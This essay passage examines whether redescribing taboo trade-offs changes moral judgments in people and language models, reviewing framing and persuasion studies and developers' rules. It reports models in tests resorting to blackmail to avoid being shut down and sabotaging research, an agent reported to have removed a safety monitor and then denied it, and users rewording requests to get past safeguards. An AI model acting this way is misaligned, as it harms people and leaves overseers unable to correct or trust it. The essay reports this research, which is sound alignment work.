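A better study would recruit people who say that nobody should ever trade a life for money, and measure their commitment several weeks before the study began. Each week for two months, three groups would read about the same hospital's decisions. The first would read blunt descriptions of money saved at a patient's expense. The second would read about the same decisions in tragic language that added no facts. The third would also learn, truthfully, which other patients the money had helped. A fourth group would read about something unrelated.

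A month after the last story, all participants would judge new cases that no one had redescribed. Before judging each case, they would say what the hospital had given up and what it had gained. They could also donate part of their payment to a patients' charity, since donations may reveal a change that their answers don't. The table shows what each account predicts, compared with the group that read unrelated stories.

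| Account | Agreement with the rule | New cases described bluntly | New cases that are hard to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redescription only narrows what the rule covers | Unchanged | Refused as often | Readers of tragic language see fewer as taboo and accept more |
| Redescription weakens the value | Lower among readers of tragic language | They accept more | They accept more, even of those they see as taboo |
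| Outrage protects the value | Higher among readers of blunt descriptions | They refuse more | They see more as taboo and refuse more |

The group that learned about other patients would help to distinguish a weakening commitment from learning. If its members became more accepting only of cases in which the money went to other patients, they would have learned to apply the rule more accurately. If readers of tragic language became more accepting of every case, including those in which the savings went to shareholders, their commitment would have worn away.

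The study would have to be large. Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, and an effect that has to last a month could well be smaller. Four groups would require at least 2,000 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. But sacred values change so little on their own that even a modest shift should stand out. A cheaper first step would be to repeat one of the drug-price experiments and ask participants, before they rate the price rise, what they think the company is giving up and what it is getting in return.

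## Do AI models give way to redescription too?

A person who has already judged Maya's case can't judge it afresh, so experiments on people usually give each description to a different group. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can start each conversation with no memory of the last. Researchers can therefore give one model a blunt version and a tragic version of the same case hundreds of times each and compare its verdicts. They ran many tests of this general kind in 2025 and 2026, and the results show that wording can change models' moral judgments. But no study seems to have directly tested whether describing a taboo trade-off as a tragic one makes a model more likely to accept it.

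### What would count as a test

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the health service was wrong to refuse Maya's treatment, then changes one thing and asks again in a new conversation.

| What changes | Example | What a different verdict would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The words | "Kept the money" becomes "made an agonising choice" | The model gives way to relabelling |
| A fact | The money pays for nurses who should save five babies | The model takes other patients into account |
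| An argument | "An exception for one child is unfair to the rest" | The model accepts a reason, which may be good or bad |
| The pressure | "You're wrong, think again" | The model gives way to insistence |

A study can isolate the effect of the description only by changing the wording and nothing else. Even that is hard to do cleanly, because the word "agonising" also gives the model information about how the director felt.

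*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of a small model from Meta, proposes a strict test for what it calls a "vocabulary trap", in which incidental wording changes a verdict, or the reasons that matter to it, although everything morally relevant stays the same. Researchers would write matched paraphrases, have the moral equivalence of each pair checked independently, run every paraphrase repeatedly, and code the verdicts by a rule fixed in advance. They would then alter the parts of the network that respond to the suspect words and see whether the verdict changed. The study found patterns worth testing this way, but the trap remains a hypothesis.

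The repeated runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same question. If it reverses its verdict in 8% of identical repeats and in 10% of runs with a new wording, the new wording has had almost no effect.

### Yes, no and the default

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and several language models moral dilemmas in which a rule conflicted with the greater good. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the same choice was worded as refraining from an act instead of doing it.

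*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses 20 dilemmas from the same materials to separate a model's stance on the act from its preference for a particular word or position. Nineteen of the stories match the originals exactly, so the researchers could compare the models with people who had read the same text. They rewrote the other story so that the main character had to make an active decision, and left it out of the comparison because people had judged a different version.

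*OMIT the Action* (2026) tests the preference for inaction by reversing the default, so that whatever would have happened automatically now requires somebody's decision. The rest of the dilemma stays the same. The reversal changes who does what as well as the wording, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Under one of the study's prompts, the model gives a tentative answer, judges the reversed version as though it were new, and then answers the original question. This resembles the suggestion that a listener should see both descriptions before deciding.

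### Loaded words and one-sided stories

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) is the closest of these studies to Maya's case, because its models had to choose between patients. The study gave four models new information about wealth, race or caring responsibilities, in either neutral or morally charged words, and recorded how often each model switched to the other patient.

| Model | Effect of charged wording on switching |
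|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Raised it to nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Doubled it for wealth, hardly changed it for caring responsibilities |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Larger effects for race and caring responsibilities, little change for wealth |
| Kimi K2.5 | Larger effects for race and caring responsibilities |

The researchers also measured how much the new information changed the probability of choosing the other patient. In all four models, information about race changed it more when the wording was charged than when it was neutral. For caring responsibilities, the wording made no notable difference. The two measures can differ because a small change in probability is enough to reverse a choice when a model is almost evenly split between the patients.

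Some of these switches may not be mistakes. Morally charged words can bring a consideration, such as past discrimination, into a model's answer, just as a newspaper article on free speech reminded Druckman's readers of a principle. But the differences between models are hard to defend. If a charged description of wealth gives a good reason to reconsider, it should have affected DeepSeek's model about as much as GPT-5.2.

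A model can also become less sensitive to the order of options while becoming slightly more likely to accept a user's framing. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained on moral argument, with the model scoring its own answers. On ambiguous dilemmas, changing the order of the options reversed the original model's verdict in 14.3% of cases and the trained model's in 6.6%. But when given posts from users describing their own situations, the trained model accepted the user's framing 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2% for the original. A separate model acting as judge also found an increase, of 4.3 percentage points, though the two judges disagreed widely about how often the framing was a problem at all.

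The same study includes a test in which a model hears about a moral conflict from each side in turn. The original model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases, and training barely changed this (44.0%). Giving the original model worked examples to imitate reduced the figure to 26.8%, and reversals caused by the order of the options fell to 2.1%. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, so measuring only the reversals would have overstated the benefit of the examples.

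*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses an edit that is closer to pure redescription. The instructions are to add a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong, without changing any events, actions or outcomes. This adds only the narrator's opinion of himself. In another version, the narrator reports that friends agree with him, which is closer to social pressure, like the false community averages that influenced the men in Barcelona.

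Models can also fail to apply a rule they know. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could often state a cultural taboo when asked about it directly, yet ignored it when an innocent-looking question involved it without naming it. The linguistic context of the question also made a difference.

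None of this work compares a taboo description of a trade with a tragic one. Research on value trade-offs in models has mostly had other aims. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a theory of polite speech to measure how models balance a speaker's goals. The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could rewrite the hospital administrator's dilemma using the four kinds of change, then ask each model for a verdict and a statement of what the hospital gave up and gained. The second answer would show whether a softer verdict came from the model seeing the case differently.

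### Persuasion over several turns

In a long conversation, a speaker can try one description after another. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on general knowledge and safety questions with known answers. Over three turns, a persuader pushed each model either away from a correct answer or towards one. The first turn usually had the largest effect. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the nine, resisted well on safety questions, but on difficult knowledge questions it kept its correct answer only 27.32% of the time after three misleading turns.

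The persuaders used arguments, false claims and pressure, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of redescription. The difference between the two sets of questions is more useful because it suggests that a model's firmness varies with the subject, and that a developer who tests it only on dangerous requests will learn little about how it handles ordinary disputes.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one model tries to change another's opinion about how to answer a user. Some persuaders may appeal only to facts and research. Others must work out what the target model cares about and connect their own position to those values, which the instructions call moral reframing. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7%.

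That is a large shift, but even the persuader using values makes arguments, and ten rounds of disagreement are also a form of insistence. Separating these effects would need a third persuader that kept repeating the same point and a fourth that only renamed the act.

### When a model writes the reframing

Language models can also do the persuading, with people as the audience. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for political positions using different strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, while those told to use moral reframing did worse than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. This is consistent with the modest results of moral reframing in the large climate experiments. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate,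 so people persuaded by new facts from a chatbot have good reason to check them.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested whether models that argue consistently from one moral theory, either deontology or utilitarianism, shift people's own moral leanings. Its two preregistered studies also examined whether a shift lasts for weeks and carries over to judgements of real policies. Going by the title, the models did reshape people's morality. Because they argued openly for a theory, this is persuasion about the values themselves. Nobody appears to have had a model redescribe taboo trade-offs as tragic ones and then measured people's outrage.

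### What the developers ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a document it calls a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, and hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might have written. The constitution also lists a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do whatever the context, such as helping someone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

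Claude's hard constraints work much as sacred values are supposed to. They determine which options are open before any weighing starts, so Claude should not weigh them against other considerations. It should stay firm even when an argument for crossing one seems compelling, including an argument it came up with itself. It may admit that the argument is plausible and still refuse.

This defends the rule against arguments better than against redescription, because a speaker who redescribes an act claims that the rule doesn't cover it. The constitution limits the hard constraints to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, and leaves unclear cases to judgement. A description that makes a flagrant case look unclear would therefore lead Claude to use judgement instead of applying the rule, even if the speaker never disputes the rule.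 The constitution partly addresses this by treating a conclusion that clashes with values most people share as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect human agency and show care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

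The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous one, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, he reports that the red lines are unchanged. He also picks out three additions that bear on redescription:

- Models should follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions.
- They should not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.
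- Unless somebody explicitly instructs them otherwise, they should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation.

The rule about side effects is meant to counter one redescription, "this is only a simulation." The phrase changes how an act looks but not what it does, so a model that accepts it may delete real files.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. If he is right, the examples help least in the cases where redescription can have an effect, those that could fall under one rule or another. Both companies are also describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week earlier OpenAI had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and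 then denied it.

### Training with reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether a model keeps a commitment better when it has learned the reasons for it. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, a model reads in company emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept being wiped. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong after different kinds of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

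| Training data | Size in tokens | Wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals that explain the reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the temptation and the model only discusses it, but a model trained on them still behaved better when it faced a temptation itself. It also did better than the other versions on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test score but not the audit result. The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%.

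Kutasov and colleagues print some of the models' explanations, which differ much as a tragic trade-off differs from a taboo one. A model that chose blackmail called it "an ethical gray area" and weighed it against its main goal of serving American interests, which it could no longer pursue if wiped. No one had suggested this description to it. After training on the advice, the model called the same act manipulative and unethical and decided to comply with the shutdown. The training seems to have changed how the model understood the choice, although a written explanation may not reveal what actually caused the decision.

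The researchers also found that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. This is one of the cleanest redescriptions in the literature because the act and its consequences stayed the same, though it changed who was acting rather than what they were giving up.

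In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. But the beliefs the model reported as its own still differed from those it reported as Claude's, which suggests that its commitments were partly attached to a character it could stop playing.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who found the same failure when they trained on examples resembling the test. The better methods they describe are exceptions they set out to find. They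 experimented mainly on older and smaller models, and say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Lindsey's statement comes seven months later and covers a wider range of work, but it summarises the team's experience and is not an experiment. It is the safer guide to how much to trust training that nobody has tested in new settings.

Neither study varied the description of a trade while holding the rest constant. Training with reasons might help a model recognise blackmail under another name, because a model that knows why an act is wrong has more to go on than the act's label. It might equally give the model more considerations to weigh, and so more ways to justify an exception. The results so far favour the first possibility, but only for wrongs that the scenarios made fairly obvious.

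### How models resemble people, and how they don't

Like the invented citizens' panel, a model has to decide whether a rule covers a case before the rule can affect what it does. The models that could recite cultural taboos but did not apply them are an example of this gap between knowing a rule and applying it. A developer who asks a model whether it would ever help with blackmail and gets a firm no has learned what the rule is, but not how widely the model applies it.

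People also feel outrage, which can lead them to reaffirm a threatened value. There is no evidence that models have a comparable defence. A model may write an indignant refusal, but no study has found that refusing makes it firmer afterwards, and it usually starts each new conversation from the same point.

That fresh start also has an advantage. People may drift from one exception to the next, but a model that makes an exception in one conversation does not carry it into later ones unless it remembers that conversation or its developer trains it on it. A model may still drift within a single long conversation, as GPT-5's shifting beliefs suggest.

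Scale may be the most important difference. The director of a health service makes one announcement, and each listener hears it once or twice. A user can try one wording on a model, start again and try another. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and that makes matters worse in one way. Millions of users talk to copies of the same model, so a phrase that works once will probably work again, whereas a phrase that works on one person may fail on the next. Some people deliberately reword requests to get past a model's safeguards, and developers look for such attempts and strengthen the safeguards in response.

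The same property helps the developer, who can ask a model to judge a case under 500 descriptions before releasing it, find the descriptions that change its verdict, and retrain it. No one can test a hospital committee this way before it starts work. Lindsey's warning bears on whether the retraining also works for descriptions the developer did not try.

A model's written reasoning can show how it classified a case, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so his team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

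### Fixed lines or case-by-case judgement?

Since descriptions can sway judgement, there is a case for giving models more fixed lines. In announcing its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that such lines make behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test. They also let a model hold its position even when it can't win the argument, which is useful for a system that talks to millions of people, including some skilled persuaders.

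A rule against lying to developers, with no exceptions, also has a less obvious benefit for the developers themselves. They can be persuaded by a description of a lie as a tragic choice as easily as anybody else. If a model lies to them and explains that the lie served a higher purpose, some may be convinced, and the company may then fail to treat the incident as a warning. An absolute rule makes the incident harder to redescribe afterwards.

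But even a rule that allows no weighing requires someone to judge which cases it covers. "Never help to make a weapon of mass destruction" leaves open whether answering a question about vaccine research counts as help. A broad reading blocks legitimate work, while a narrow one allows a speaker to get a forbidden request accepted by redescribing it. A developer who replaces judgement with rules therefore still relies on judgement, but at an earlier step, where it may be harder to see.

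An overly rigid rule also stops a model from taking true information into account. Suppose a hospital's model were forbidden ever to approve refusing life-saving treatment because of its cost. It would condemn the director's decision about Maya even after learning about the newborn unit and the five babies. The rule would protect the model against relabelling but make it useless for the decision. Anthropic similarly says that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw or when a model follows them too rigidly.

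A model that learns only to resist persuasion may reject corrections as well as misleading claims, so *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* tested models on both. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a balance of the two, its accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from about 4% to 77%, and it remained open to corrections. The questions had right answers, however, so corrections could be told apart from deception during training. To train a model the same way on a trade between one patient and five others, people would first have to agree on which changes of mind count as corrections.

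It would be sensible to reserve fixed lines for acts that are easy to recognise, have almost no legitimate exceptions and would do enormous harm if the model got them wrong. Helping to build a biological weapon meets all of these conditions, and both companies treat it as a line. Rationing medical care doesn't reliably meet any of them, so the model does better to ask the questions that a fair redescription has to answer, starting with whether the added facts are true. It could also restate the case bluntly to itself before judging, much as *OMIT the Action* has models judge the reversed version first, though nobody has shown that this works for taboo trade-offs.

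The hardest cases lie between the two, where an act is grave but its boundaries are unclear, such as deceiving someone for their own safety. OpenAI's rule about simulations shows a third approach, which is to forbid the model from relying on a particular description when the consequences could be real. Such rules are easy to state and test, but developers can write them only for redescriptions that someone has already noticed.
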